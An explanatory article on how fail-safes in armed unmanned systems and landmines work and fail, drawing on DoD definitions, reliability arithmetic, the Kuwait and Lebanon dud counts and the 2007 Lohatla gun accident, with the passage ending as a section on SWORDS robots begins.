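# When the fail-safe fails in armed unmanned systems

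## What a fail-safe is and how it can fail

A fail-safe is a design feature that puts a system into a safe state when something goes wrong. On some lawnmowers, for example, the blade stops when the user lets go of the handle. Armed unmanned systems are aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and munitions that carry weapons and have no crew aboard. They may have several fail-safes: an abort command, a programmed response to a lost radio link, a timer that makes a munition destroy itself, and often a person at a distance who can intervene.

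These features matter more when nobody is aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) notes that a human operator prevents some failures in a crewed system, and that an unmanned design needs redundant safeguards to do the same job. Stopping, as the lawnmower does, is also less dependable on a weapon, where a fail-safe can work as designed and still not protect people. An aircraft whose engine stops comes down, and a munition that goes dead on the ground may still hold live explosive.

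### Degrees of autonomy

Much of the vocabulary for autonomy in weapons comes from US policy. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 ("Autonomy in Weapon Systems")* (2023) calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still do other tasks alone, such as finding and tracking possible targets, timing the shot and steering itself in the last seconds. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system lets a person stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon malfunctions. The directive does not cover mines.

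A "specific group" is a narrow category that includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes an unclear case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. An operator selected that formation, but it is uncertain whether the drones may now hunt single tanks that supposedly belonged to it.

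Academic writers more often speak of a human "in the loop", who must approve each attack, and a human "on the loop", who watches and can stop one. According to Just Security, these terms roughly match the semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories. The category also depends on how an armed force uses the weapon. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still made the final decision on each target, which would put that person in the loop. Specialists also use the words loosely. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the weapon itself, then calls Russia's V2U drone fully autonomous in the next sentence.

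The categories matter to a study of fail-safes mainly because they determine what happens if the operator does nothing. Suppose a jammer cuts the operator off before any target has been chosen. A semi-autonomous weapon then has nothing it may attack. An operator-supervised weapon can still attack, because the operator's role after activation is to stop it. For an unsupervised autonomous weapon, the last human safeguard was the decision to switch it on. The protection in the semi-autonomous case is also limited, because it ends once the operator has chosen a target. Some semi-autonomous homing munitions lock on to a target only after launch, and the US Department of Defense accepts that they rely on tactics and procedures to make it likely that the seeker finds only the chosen target.

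US practice may move towards supervision. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 to envision systems in which AI initiates actions and humans monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The definitions given here date from January 2023, and a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days. Analysts at CSIS want the new text to cover targeting software as well as the drones and munitions it directs.

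### The safe state

US Department of Defense engineers define a safe state as one in which the system poses an acceptable risk for its current mode and surroundings. They give the example of "weapons armed", which is unsafe in storage or before deployment but safe, "except to the enemy", during an attack.

The example depends on a distinction between states and modes. A state is the condition of the system itself, such as armed or unarmed. A mode is what people are using the system for at the time, such as transit, maintenance, training or attack. A robot with a live gun and a running motor is in the same state at the front and in the workshop, so an engineer has to know the mode to judge whether that state is acceptable. Safety analysis consists largely of checking the combinations of state and mode, and the changes from one combination to another, for danger.

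The guide's glossary defines a safe state more strictly, as one in which a system can do no harm to humans or other entities. No weapon on an attack could meet that standard, so the definition based on acceptable risk is the usable one. But somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the designer cannot decide this once for every situation. For example, cutting all power suits a ground robot in a depot but would bring an aircraft down on whatever lay below it.

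Operators may also not know which state a system is in. The US Department of Defense describes an aircraft with orders to return to base if it loses its link. The link drops while the aircraft's weapons have power, just after its operator has commanded it to fire. If contact returns a minute later, the operator needs to know whether the weapon fired, whether it is still live, and whether the old command still stands. The department says aircraft and weapons should default to the state the operators planned for. Its general rule is to treat an unmanned system as unsafe until someone has verified that it is safe.

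### The main safeguards

An attack by an unmanned system has several stages, and designers place safeguards at most of them. Unless another source is cited, the details here come from US Department of Defense engineers.

Arming interlocks, which block one step until some other condition holds, act earliest. Designers keep electrical power away from the firing circuit until as late as possible, so that a short circuit cannot set the weapon off. On a defensive weapon, the same separation also guards against firing on a false radar image. Firing should then require two different messages, arm followed by fire, each triggered by a separate action by the controller.

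Target identification is meant to prevent attacks on friendly forces and bystanders. It can use the weapon's sensors, identification friend or foe (IFF, a coded radio exchange that identifies friendly aircraft) and human judgement. In one of the engineers' examples, a controller mistakenly asks to fire on friendly troops, and a commander who recognises them refuses.

Limits on area and time confine an attack to the place and period the commander intended. Under the US Department of Defense's directive, a weapon that cannot finish within those limits must break off the attack or ask the operator for further input. The engineers add an expiry time to each approved target, because other people may move there after it is approved.

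Lost-link behaviour takes over after a set time without contact. The system then does what its designers or operators chose beforehand: it flies to a return point, backs out along a preset route at reduced speed, or crashes in a safe zone. An aircraft with no return point in its software would keep flying out of range.

An abort is a command that stops the current action, such as movement or a firing sequence, and puts the system in a safe state. Self-destruction and self-deactivation are for munitions that have not detonated. A self-destructing munition blows itself up after a set time, while a self-deactivating one stops working when a part it needs, such as a battery, runs out. The engineers want both methods to avoid harming neighbouring systems and to leave no unexploded ordnance, and they want a system to alert its operator before it destroys itself.

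The human operator is also a safeguard. An operator can override the machine, by taking control from it or changing what it is doing, and can notice dangers its designers didn't foresee. On a remotely operated system, though, the abort, the override and the operator's view of events may all depend on one radio link. An enemy who jams that link disables all three at once, leaving only the safeguards on board the machine.

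### Four ways for a safeguard to fail

The US Department of Defense defines "failure" broadly, to include malfunctions, coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. This section sorts failures into four kinds by their effect on a safeguard rather than by their cause. The examples that begin with "suppose" are invented.

If a safeguard doesn't act when it is needed, engineers call this a dangerous failure. Suppose an operator sees children walk into the target area and presses the abort switch, but a corroded contact in the drone's receiver blocks the command and the drone continues its attack.

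A false trip occurs when a safeguard acts even though it isn't needed. For example, a faulty temperature sensor might trigger an interlock that shuts down a ship's automatic gun while the gun is tracking an incoming missile.

A safeguard may act as designed and still leave the system in a dangerous state. Suppose a drone loses its link and flies to the return point its crew entered that morning, where a field hospital has since opened. The drone lands beside the hospital carrying a live bomb. The US Department of Defense gives the example of an unmanned boat whose steering cable snapped. The boat correctly detected the failure and went into its preset safe state, which left it spinning until it ran out of fuel. The engineers note that a remote shut-off switch would have been an alternative.

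A safeguard can also act too late. A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives on it. Suppose the dive lasts 7 seconds. The video reaches the operator after 1 second, she needs 4 seconds to recognise that the people below are civilians and press abort, the command takes 1 second to arrive, and the munition takes 2 seconds to pull up. The total is 8 seconds, so the abort comes a second too late even though every part worked.

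For the people on the ground, a late abort is no better than a missing one, but the remedies differ. Redundancy, which engineers usually try first, works mainly against safeguards that do not act. A second receiver would have helped the operator with the corroded contact, but a second copy of the return routine would not have helped the hospital, because both copies would steer for the same coordinates. To prevent that failure, somebody has to check during the mission whether the chosen safe state is still safe. Preventing a late abort takes a shorter chain of steps, or a decision before the dive begins.

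### The arithmetic of redundancy

Redundancy means having more than one way to perform the same safety function. For example, a system might have two safeguards, either of which can stop it, and each might fail 1 time in 100 when needed. Each safeguard's probability of failure, p, is then 0.01. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail is p × p = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. For N such safeguards, the probability that all fail is p to the power N, so with three it is 1 in a million.

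In practice the figure is rarely that good. In *Probability of failure on demand of safety instrumented function*, Iddir (2015) takes the same formula from the international standard ISO 12489 and warns that some causes can make redundant equipment fail simultaneously, which engineers call a common-cause failure. On an armed drone, the cause might be a power supply shared by both safeguards, a software error in both, or a jammer that blocks both radio channels.

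A simple way to count such failures is to assume that a fixed share of each safeguard's failures comes from a cause that disables all of them. Let the share be 5%. The other 95% remain independent, and two safeguards then fail together with probability

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.0005 + 0.00009 = 0.00059

or about 1 time in 1,700. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction beta and the method the beta-factor model, and the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 suggests it. The 5% here is an assumption for the sake of the example.

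The second safeguard is still well worth having, since 1 in 1,700 is seventeen times better than 1 in 100. But it is about six times worse than the 1 in 10,000 that would be expected if the two were independent, and the shared cause accounts for roughly 85% of the remaining risk. A third safeguard of the same kind hardly helps. It almost eliminates the independent term, but the 0.0005 chance of a shared failure remains, so the result stops at about 1 in 2,000. Cutting the shared fraction from 5% to 1% helps far more, because two safeguards then fail together about 1 time in 5,000. For this reason the US Department of Defense asks for safety features that are independent as well as numerous, meaning that no failure of another safeguard can disable them.

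The calculation treats failures as chance events that happen at a steady rate. That is reasonable for corroded contacts, but an enemy who jams or deceives a weapon looks for whatever its safeguards have in common. A shared fraction that engineers measured on a peacetime test range could therefore be much too low for a battlefield.

### What false trips cost

Each added safeguard can also stop the system by mistake. Suppose two safeguards each trip falsely on 1 mission in 100, independently of each other. If either can stop the system, the chance of a false stop is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, or almost 1 mission in 50. This is about twice the rate for one safeguard.

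Designers can instead stop the system only when both safeguards agree. False trips then become rare, but dangerous failures double because a failure in either safeguard can prevent a stop. A common compromise is to fit three safeguards and stop the system when any two agree. The table compares these arrangements for safeguards that each fail to act 1 time in 100 and trip falsely 1 time in 100. The last column assumes that false trips are independent.

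| Arrangement | Fails to stop when it should, all failures independent | The same, with 5% common-cause | Stops when it should not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One safeguard | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two, either can stop the system | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 50 |
| Three, any one can stop the system | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 34 |
| Two, both must agree | 1 in 50 | 1 in 52 | 1 in 10,000 |
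| Three, any two must agree | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 3,400 |

*Musings on a 1oo2 Architecture*, a post on the chip maker Analog Devices' engineering blog, reproduces the IEC 61508 diagram for a pair of safeguards, either of which is enough on its own. Each safeguard can fail dangerously or safely, but the diagram counts only dangerous failures and common causes, and omits safe failures.

A false trip can happen on any mission, but a dangerous failure can happen only when there is something to stop. Suppose that a real need to abort arises on 1 mission in 1,000, or 100 times in 100,000 missions. Over those 100,000 missions, a single safeguard would miss the need once and wrongly stop 1,000 missions. Two safeguards with 5% common-cause failures would miss it 0.06 times on average and wrongly stop 1,990 missions. The second safeguard therefore prevents about one unwanted attack but causes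 about 990 more lost missions. Most people would readily accept that trade-off on training flights. It is harder to accept if the weapon defends a ship and some of the lost missions are failures to intercept a missile.

A US Department of Defense directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. An unintended engagement is the use of force against a person or object that the operator did not mean to attack. The directive explicitly rules out reading this definition as a requirement never to fire, even though that would be the surest way to prevent all unintended engagements.

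The abort switch involves the same trade-off. The US Department of Defense's engineers describe a switch that needs two separate actions in a fixed order, so that an accidental bump cannot end a mission. Two actions take longer than one, so they also want a layout that lets the operator finish both in time to prevent an accident. For test ranges and training, where a needless abort does little harm, they suggest considering whether several people should each be able to order a cease-fire.

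## Landmines that must have a second safeguard

A landmine needs no operator once laid. It explodes when a person or vehicle comes close enough, whether that is a soldier during the war or a farmer ten years later. Nobody can send it an abort command, so its makers have to build in any protection for bystanders beforehand. Treaties have included rules on such protection for sea mines since 1907. The present rules for landmines require both a fail-safe and a backup, and set numerical limits on how often the two may fail.

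### The Hague rules of 1907

Diplomats signed the *Convention Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, usually called Hague Convention VIII, in October 1907, and it entered into force in January 1910. A contact mine explodes when a ship touches it. According to the text published by the US State Department, a drifting contact mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored one must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target.

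These rules require one safeguard per weapon, with no backup, and set no permitted failure rate. They also allow an anchored mine to stay live for as long as its cable holds. According to *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a history of the treaty, the treaty has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 and does not cover modern influence mines, which can detonate without touching a ship. It has still influenced customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states through their practice.

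In 1944, a torpedo fired by the American submarine USS Tang circled back and sank her. The loss exposed a gap in the Hague rule on torpedoes. The obvious way to comply with the rule is a device that disarms a torpedo at the end of its run, but this torpedo was still running when it hit. The crew needed a safeguard that disarmed the torpedo once it had turned too far.

### The limits in Amended Protocol II

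The modern rules for landmines are in the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), known as Amended Protocol II. It is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which governments now also discuss autonomous weapons. The protocol entered into force in December 1998, and the United Nations listed 106 parties in mid-2025.

The protocol's numerical limits apply mainly to remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which armies scatter by artillery, rocket or aircraft and which explode when a person approaches. Under the protocol's technical annex, no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a self-deactivation feature as a backup, so that no more than 1 activated mine in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

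Suppose an army scatters 10,000 of these mines and all of them arm. Up to 1,000 may survive the first safeguard, and up to 10 may survive both. The backup may therefore fail in 10 of the 1,000 cases that reach it, or 1%:

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

The annex does not state the 1% figure, which assumes that the self-destruct mechanism only just meets the annex's requirement. If the mechanism failed in just 1% of mines, 100 would survive, and the backup could then fail in 10% of those without breaking the overall limit. Either way, the relevant failure rate for the backup is its rate in mines that have already failed to self-destruct. Testing it on mines in working order can overstate its reliability if a common cause tends to disable both mechanisms.

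The limits cover only "activated" mines, so a mine that never arms does not count towards either one. They are also standards for design and construction, so an army can comply without ever counting the mines it left on a battlefield. In the example, 990 of the 1,000 mines left on the ground would be dead, but a clearance team that could not tell which 10 were live would have to treat all 1,000 as dangerous.

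Other mines have looser rules. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same limits unless the army fences, marks and guards the minefield, and clears it before leaving. If an enemy attack drives the army away, these duties lapse until it regains control. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol sets no percentages for them. Governments could also defer the limits for older mines for up to nine years after the protocol entered into force. During that time, a scattered anti-personnel mine had to meet the requirements for only one of the two safeguards.

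### Why a dead battery is a good backup

For a mine to self-destruct, its timer has to keep counting, a circuit has to send a current, and a detonator has to fire. If any of these steps fails, the mine stays intact. Self-deactivation, the second safeguard, only requires the battery to run down, which will happen anyway.

The battery's main advantage is that its failure disables the weapon along with the safeguard. Suppose a mine has a 15-day timer, and a faulty battery dies after two days. The self-destruct mechanism has no power and cannot act, which would normally be dangerous. But the fuze has no power either, so the mine cannot fire.

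Self-deactivation only works if the weapon depends on the part that runs out, so the protocol requires that part to be "essential to the operation of the munition". An anti-handling device, which sets off a mine when someone tampers with it, could have its own power supply and stay live after the main fuze had stopped working. The protocol therefore prohibits self-deactivating mines with an anti-handling device designed to do that.

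False trips matter much less on a mine than on the ship's gun discussed earlier. According to the US Army's field manual on mines, quoted in GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), scatterable mines test their own circuits as they arm. About 0.5% fail this test and blow up at once. The rest self-destruct after 80% to 100% of the set time, so a 4-hour mine may explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes. The army loses a few mines and a little time, so a designer can err on the side of destroying the mine too soon.

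The M85 is an Israeli submunition, one of the small bombs that a larger shell, rocket or bomb scatters over an area. It has a self-destruct mechanism but no battery to run down. It is meant to explode on impact, so it is not a mine in the protocol's sense, but one that fails to explode can kill people long afterwards, as a mine can. Israel Military Industries developed it because older American submunitions had high failure rates.

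*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) describes how the M85 submunition's fuze works. An artillery shell opens 400 to 600 metres above the ground and throws out 49 spinning submunitions. On each one, a ribbon drags in the air and unscrews the striker, which frees a slide inside the fuze. The spin pushes the slide into its armed position, which lights a slow-burning pyrotechnic delay. When the submunition lands, the striker should hit the detonator. If that fails, the delay should set off the detonator 15 seconds after being lit, usually 5 to 7 seconds after impact.

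The M85's two ways of exploding are far from independent. Both require the slide to move all the way, and King and colleagues count at least 20 things that can go wrong before that point. For example, a neighbouring submunition may crimp the fuze as they leave the shell, or the ribbon may tear off. Both ways also use the same detonator, so a faulty detonator makes both fail.

About half of the unexploded submunitions that the researchers found in Lebanon from normally opened shells were fully armed. Their impact fuzes and self-destruct mechanisms had both failed, and they had nothing else to make them safe over time. In April 2007, a woman in the village of Aynata died when she disturbed a buried M85 while gardening. Armed M85s are also harder to clear than the older American types, because disposal experts cannot push the slide back by hand.

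### The count in Kuwait

The US Department of Defense has claimed far better performance for its mines than the protocol demands. GAO, the agency that audits the US government for Congress, reported in 2002 that the department put the reliability of self-destruction at 99.99% and of self-deactivation at over 99.999%. These figures came from tests of almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground over 14 years, which left no live mines.

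The 67,000 trials without a failure are strong evidence that, in test conditions, few mines stay live: fewer than about 1 in 22,000, with 95% confidence. The trials provide less evidence about the backup, because if self-destruction fails 1 time in 10,000, only about seven of the mines would have needed the backup. Separate battery tests could provide more evidence, but GAO does not describe any.

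US forces reported using 117,634 self-destructing mines in the 1991 Gulf War, almost all of them Gator mines dropped by aircraft, with timers of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. After the war, the Kuwaiti government paid an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems (CMS), to clear one of the battlefield's seven sectors in Kuwait. CMS reported finding 1,977 unexploded American scatterable mines in that sector. GAO calculated that, at the Defense Department's claimed failure rate, all the mines used in the war should have left about 12 unexploded.

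The 1,977 mines are 1.7% of the mines that US forces reported using. If the records are right, the true rate was probably higher, because the count leaves out six sectors of Kuwait and all of Iraq. According to the Army's field manual, 2% to 5% of scatterable mines fail to self-destruct as intended, which fits the count much better than the department's 0.01%. An Army study from 2000 found that RAAM, an anti-tank mine fired by artillery, had even higher dud rates of over 7% with a short timer and over 10% with a long one.

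The Department of Defense rejected GAO's use of the count. It said CMS had misidentified ordnance and confused the names of mine systems. It also pointed out that the company had reported 746 RAAM duds although US forces had fired only 432. The department accused GAO of confusing landmines with other unexploded ordnance, and said there was no evidence that American mines had caused any of the US casualties in question.

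GAO replied that the department had supplied no alternative data and had used the CMS figures in its own study. The department's programme manager for mines had also visited the clearance work and thought the company's records thorough and accurate. The RAAM discrepancy remains unexplained, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact total. But excluding all the RAAM duds still leaves 1,231 mines, about a hundred times the expected number.

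Part of the gap may come from mines that never armed. In the tests GAO cites, 3% of Gator anti-tank mines and 5% of Gator anti-personnel mines failed to arm after surviving the landing. At those rates, roughly 4,000 of the Gator mines dropped in 1991 would have stayed unarmed, probably without a running self-destruct timer. If the department's 99.99% describes only mines that armed, it could be correct even with thousands of intact mines in the desert. GAO did not make this calculation, and it would not explain the surplus of RAAMs. GAO's sources in the department suggested misuse of the mines, higher dud rates than reported, or the use of many thousands more mines than the records showed.

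A failure rate of 2% or even 5% would be well within the protocol's 10% limit, which did not exist in 1991. It is unclear whether the mines would have met the second limit, one in 1,000. That would allow about 118 working mines from the whole war, but the CMS count does not separate live mines from those with dead batteries. Former CMS employees told GAO that they had seen what they thought were Gator mines explode with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war. They suspected that the desert heat had set the mines off, and if they were right, a dead battery had not made those mines safe.

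Self-destruction protects people only if they know when it will happen. According to an Army report, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions without reporting or recording them, and ground units later found themselves in minefields they didn't know about. The protocol requires armies to record the location of scattered mines and their self-destruct times. US disposal experts wait 22 days before approaching Gator duds, about one and a half times the longest timer setting.

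### The count in Lebanon

Israel fired M85 submunitions into southern Lebanon during its 2006 war with Hezbollah. The Israeli military did not release its firing data, so King and colleagues used empty shell casings and the propulsive units from the shells' bases to estimate how many shells had opened over each site. They multiplied that number by 49, the number of submunitions in each shell, and compared the result with the number of duds. They studied six of the 19 confirmed M85 sites in detail, and had enough evidence at three to calculate a failure rate.

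| Site | Shells that opened normally | Submunitions | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804 | At most 4 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805 | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

Several manufacturers and governments had claimed failure rates below 1% or 2% for self-destructing submunitions. When British forces used one of these, the M85, in Iraq in 2003, their commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. A Norwegian disposal expert who worked there remembered two to four duds per shell, or 4% to 8%, but nobody kept systematic records.

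Three sites are a small, non-random sample. As the paper acknowledges, clearance teams would never have reported a strike that left no duds. At another site, the Mines Advisory Group, a clearance charity, estimated a dud rate of only 1.5% to 3%, though it expected a fuller search to find more. Still, selection is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If each submunition failed independently 1% of the time, a shell would leave six or more duds only about once in 100,000 firings. The paper also excluded shells that had failed to open properly. Including them would have raised the rate at CBU 601 Alpha from 12.2% to 25%.

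In Norwegian tests in 2006, the self-destruct mechanism contributed little. Of 9,408 M85s fired onto hard gravel, 104 became duds, a rate of 1.11%. Sensors that could distinguish explosions on impact from later self-destruction recorded only 26 self-destructions. Of the 104 duds, 95 had never armed, so their self-destruct mechanisms could not act. The other nine had armed, but their mechanisms failed.

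The mechanism therefore worked in 26 of the 35 cases where it had a chance to, or 74%. Without it, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%. Thirty-five cases are too few for a precise estimate, but earlier Norwegian tests had also put the mechanism's reliability at 70% to 80%. In a mine, such a mechanism would fail far more often than the protocol's 10% limit allows.

Hard ground lowers the M85's failure rate in tests, because the impact fuze usually works and the backup is rarely needed. But the ground at the Lebanese sites was mostly hard too, so something else must account for much of the gap. The propellant charge may be one cause. A stronger charge makes the shell spin faster, which damages more fuzes, and the failure rate in Norway rose to 1.47% at the highest charge available. Israel has longer-barrelled guns that can use an even stronger charge. Rough handling,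 age and mistakes by gun crews may also matter, but how much each contributed cannot be determined from the study.

Governments that owned the weapon defended it in several ways. In 2006, the British Ministry of Defence combined a 2.3% failure rate from a trial in Norway with 0.74% from acceptance tests to get 1.9%. Switzerland said its version had technical modifications, but King and colleagues considered these too minor to affect most causes of failure. Some sources cited a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, a measure that counts unarmed duds as harmless. King and colleagues object that rough handling can finish arming such a dud and then set it off.

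Norway's government paid for the study and had a stake in the argument, because it opposed exempting self-destructing submunitions from the cluster munitions treaty that states were then negotiating. But Norway also had M85s in its arsenal, and in 2004 it had announced a 1% limit for its submunitions that was supposed to hold in any climate or terrain.

### An operator instead of a timer

Unlike Amended Protocol II, the Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines even if they destroy themselves, though several European states have since withdrawn from it. The United States did not join, but a presidential directive of 1998 told the Pentagon to develop alternatives so that US forces could stop using anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003. Officials interpreted the directive as allowing systems that mixed anti-personnel mines with anti-tank mines. Later administrations have rewritten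 the policy.

According to a 2001 US Army handbook quoted by GAO, one of the alternatives would have had an operator fire grenades and mine warheads by remote control, and this "man in the loop" would have made the weapon compatible with the Ottawa treaty. The Army also wanted an option that let the target set the weapon off, as with an ordinary mine, but according to the handbook, that option would not comply with the treaty.

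## The Lohatla gun accident and the SWORDS ground robots

An operator can stop a weapon only while it still responds to the controls. On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun with a crew of four swung round during an exercise at Lohatla, South Africa, and killed nine soldiers. Six months later, news sites wrongly reported that American ground robots in Iraq had turned their machine guns on US troops. Neither weapon chose its own targets, though the press presented both as machines out of control. Investigators and the robots' manufacturer described more ordinary faults: a broken mechanical link, a loose wire, a failed solder joint and an overheating motor.

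### The burst at Lohatla

The gun was an Oerlikon GDF-005, a twin-barrelled 35 mm weapon that the South African army calls the Mark V. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, described the accident to parliament four days later (*M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, 2007). Eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart "for instructional purposes", and pointed at ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. The battery had trained for weeks without ammunition, and this was its first live shoot. Another battery had done the same exercise two days before the accident, and each of its eight guns had fired 500 to 800 rounds without trouble.

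The crews had set the guns to manual. In this mode, the crew aims the gun and then clamps the barrel so it cannot move sideways. In electric mode, the barrel can move, but a computer keeps it within boundaries the crew sets in advance.

Soon after firing began, the gun at the right-hand end jammed. Technicians repaired it while the other guns kept firing, which the minister described as normal drill. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired a burst along the row. Besides the nine dead, 15 soldiers were injured.

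Accounts differ on how many shots the gun fired and how long the burst lasted. The transcript of the National Assembly (2007) gives 15 to 20 shots in "one eighth of a second", while the government's text of the same speech has "in under a second". Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reported eight shells in two seconds and a swing of 90 degrees. Newspapers put the gun's rate of fire at 550 rounds a minute, or about nine a second. If that is the rate for one barrel, an eighth of a second allows only one shot. Eight shots would take just under a second, and 15 to 20 about two seconds. The burst therefore probably lasted between one and two seconds.

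The crew could have done very little in that time. Even someone with a hand on a cut-off switch might need a second to react, and the gun would have fired about nine shells by then. The soldiers at the other seven guns had no control over it.

The first press reports described a much longer event. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, wrote that the gun spun through 360 degrees and emptied two 250-round magazines, and that an officer tried to shut it down but failed because a "computer gremlin" had taken over. Emptying those magazines would have taken about 27 seconds, which would have given someone time to attempt a shutdown, unlike a two-second burst. The minister also gave different figures for the size of the magazines (137 rounds, not 250) and the number of guns (eight, not five). He told the National Assembly that the shells had struck all the victims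 from their right. This does not show how far the gun turned, because it stood to the right of everyone else.

### What the inquiry found

The army appointed a board of inquiry under a retired major general, Johan Jooste. *Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reported the board's findings as the minister announced them in January 2008. On gun 124, the connection between the "hand-motor actuator selector" lever and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun left and right, had broken. Judging by its name, the lever switches between turning the gun by hand and by motor.

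The board's technical committee also learned that a pin had failed on a gun of this type in another country. The manufacturer had not told South Africa about the failure, how to correct the fault, or what maintenance the pins needed. Ten of the army's 48 guns turned out to have sheared pins. If those ten were spread at random, a row of eight guns would include at least one nearly nine times in ten. The army had used the guns since 1991, so a sheared pin evidently did not make a gun swing round every time it fired. The fault would therefore have been easy to miss without a deliberate inspection, which a warning from the manufacturer could have prompted.

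The board recommended inspecting and maintaining the guns before any further training, which it said should be done without live ammunition. It also called for a redesign to make the guns safer to handle, and for new tests before the army accepted them again. The army had already stopped firing all its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns, according to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly, a website that follows South Africa's parliament.

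According to Engelbrecht, the board and the police ruled out negligence and a software fault. The software theory had come partly from Richard Young, an electronics engineer whose company had worked on air defence artillery upgrades in the mid-1990s. He told the South African technology site ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times in trials. He had also heard of a warning from Oerlikon that the weapon was not designed for fully automatic control. His account is a reason to take software faults on these guns seriously, but it fits this accident poorly because the crew had set the gun to manual.

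Before the inquiry reported, Jim O'Halloran of *Jane's Land-Based Air Defence* came closer to the right explanation. In Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), he suggested a "simple mechanical failure" and said it was "not a robot gone out of control". However, he had a different failure in mind, in which a jammed shell went off and ignited the rest of the ammunition.

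The army has published the board's conclusion without the reasoning behind it. Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (January 2008) quoted the minister's spokesman as saying that the full report was unlikely to be released. A later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed that the report was complete. According to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, she said that because the incident was sensitive, the chief of the defence force would tell her the findings in person if she asked.

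The public findings leave out what force turned the gun and what happened to the clamp. The motor may have turned the gun, or recoil may have, because the two barrels sit on either side of the pivot and firing only one pushes the mount round. Perhaps nobody refastened the clamp after the repair, or perhaps it gave way. The clamp was an independent safeguard only if it could hold the gun without relying on the part of the gearbox that broke. In that case, two separate things had to go wrong.

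### Stops, firing arcs and empty ground

A firing arc is the range of directions in which a gun may shoot. The surest way to enforce it is to fit end stops, solid blocks that halt the mount at each edge of the arc. Young told Engelbrecht that, on the information he had, the stops were not in place at Lohatla. He said they would have halted the swing and disconnected the gun's electrical and hydraulic power. The published findings neither confirm nor contradict his account. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, raised a similar question about "static safety pins" that he said restrict the gun's firing area.

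Stops have to be strong enough to hold the gun. In the trials that Young described to ITWeb, engineers set up steel poles on each side of the gun, with a rope between them, to keep it from swinging, but the gun eventually knocked the poles down.

The computer's boundaries applied only in electric mode, so they were not protecting anyone that morning. They might not have helped anyway, because a computer confines a gun by controlling its motor, and stopping the motor does not stop the gun if the connection between the two has broken. An abort command cannot stop a gun that has broken loose from its motor either.

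A switch on the mount could stop the gun from firing, even if it kept turning, by cutting power to the firing mechanism whenever the barrel left its permitted arc, without waiting for a person to react. The switch would not stop a round that went off from heat or damage, as in O'Halloran's theory, because such a round needs no firing signal.

Limiting the ammunition is cruder but does not depend on detecting the fault. With five rounds loaded, the burst would have ended in about half a second. Doing this for a whole exercise would be tedious, since a gun that fires 500 rounds would need 100 reloads. It would add little work if done only for the first shots after a repair, when a new fault is most likely to appear. A defence force spokesman quoted by Hosken and colleagues said the gun at Lohatla was fully loaded.

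The layout of the range made the accident much worse. The guns stood in a row, so all seven other crews were in nearly the same direction from gun 124, between 20 and 140 metres away, and one burst could hit them all. Wider spacing would have offered little protection against a gun that can hit targets at 2,000 metres. An earth bank between the guns could have protected the crews better, as could moving the other crews out of reach while the repaired gun fired its first rounds.

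All seven crews were outside the arc in which gun 124 was supposed to fire, but inside the arc it could physically reach. A range officer planning for a broken gun has to use the arc it can reach. Mechanical stops can narrow that arc, and anyone who stays outside it does not depend on a stop command arriving in time.

### What went wrong with SWORDS

The US Army sent three armed robots called SWORDS (Special Weapons Observation Remote Reconnaissance Direct Action System) to Iraq in the summer of 2007. Each was a small tracked vehicle with an M249 light machine gun, which a soldier controlled remotely from a terminal.

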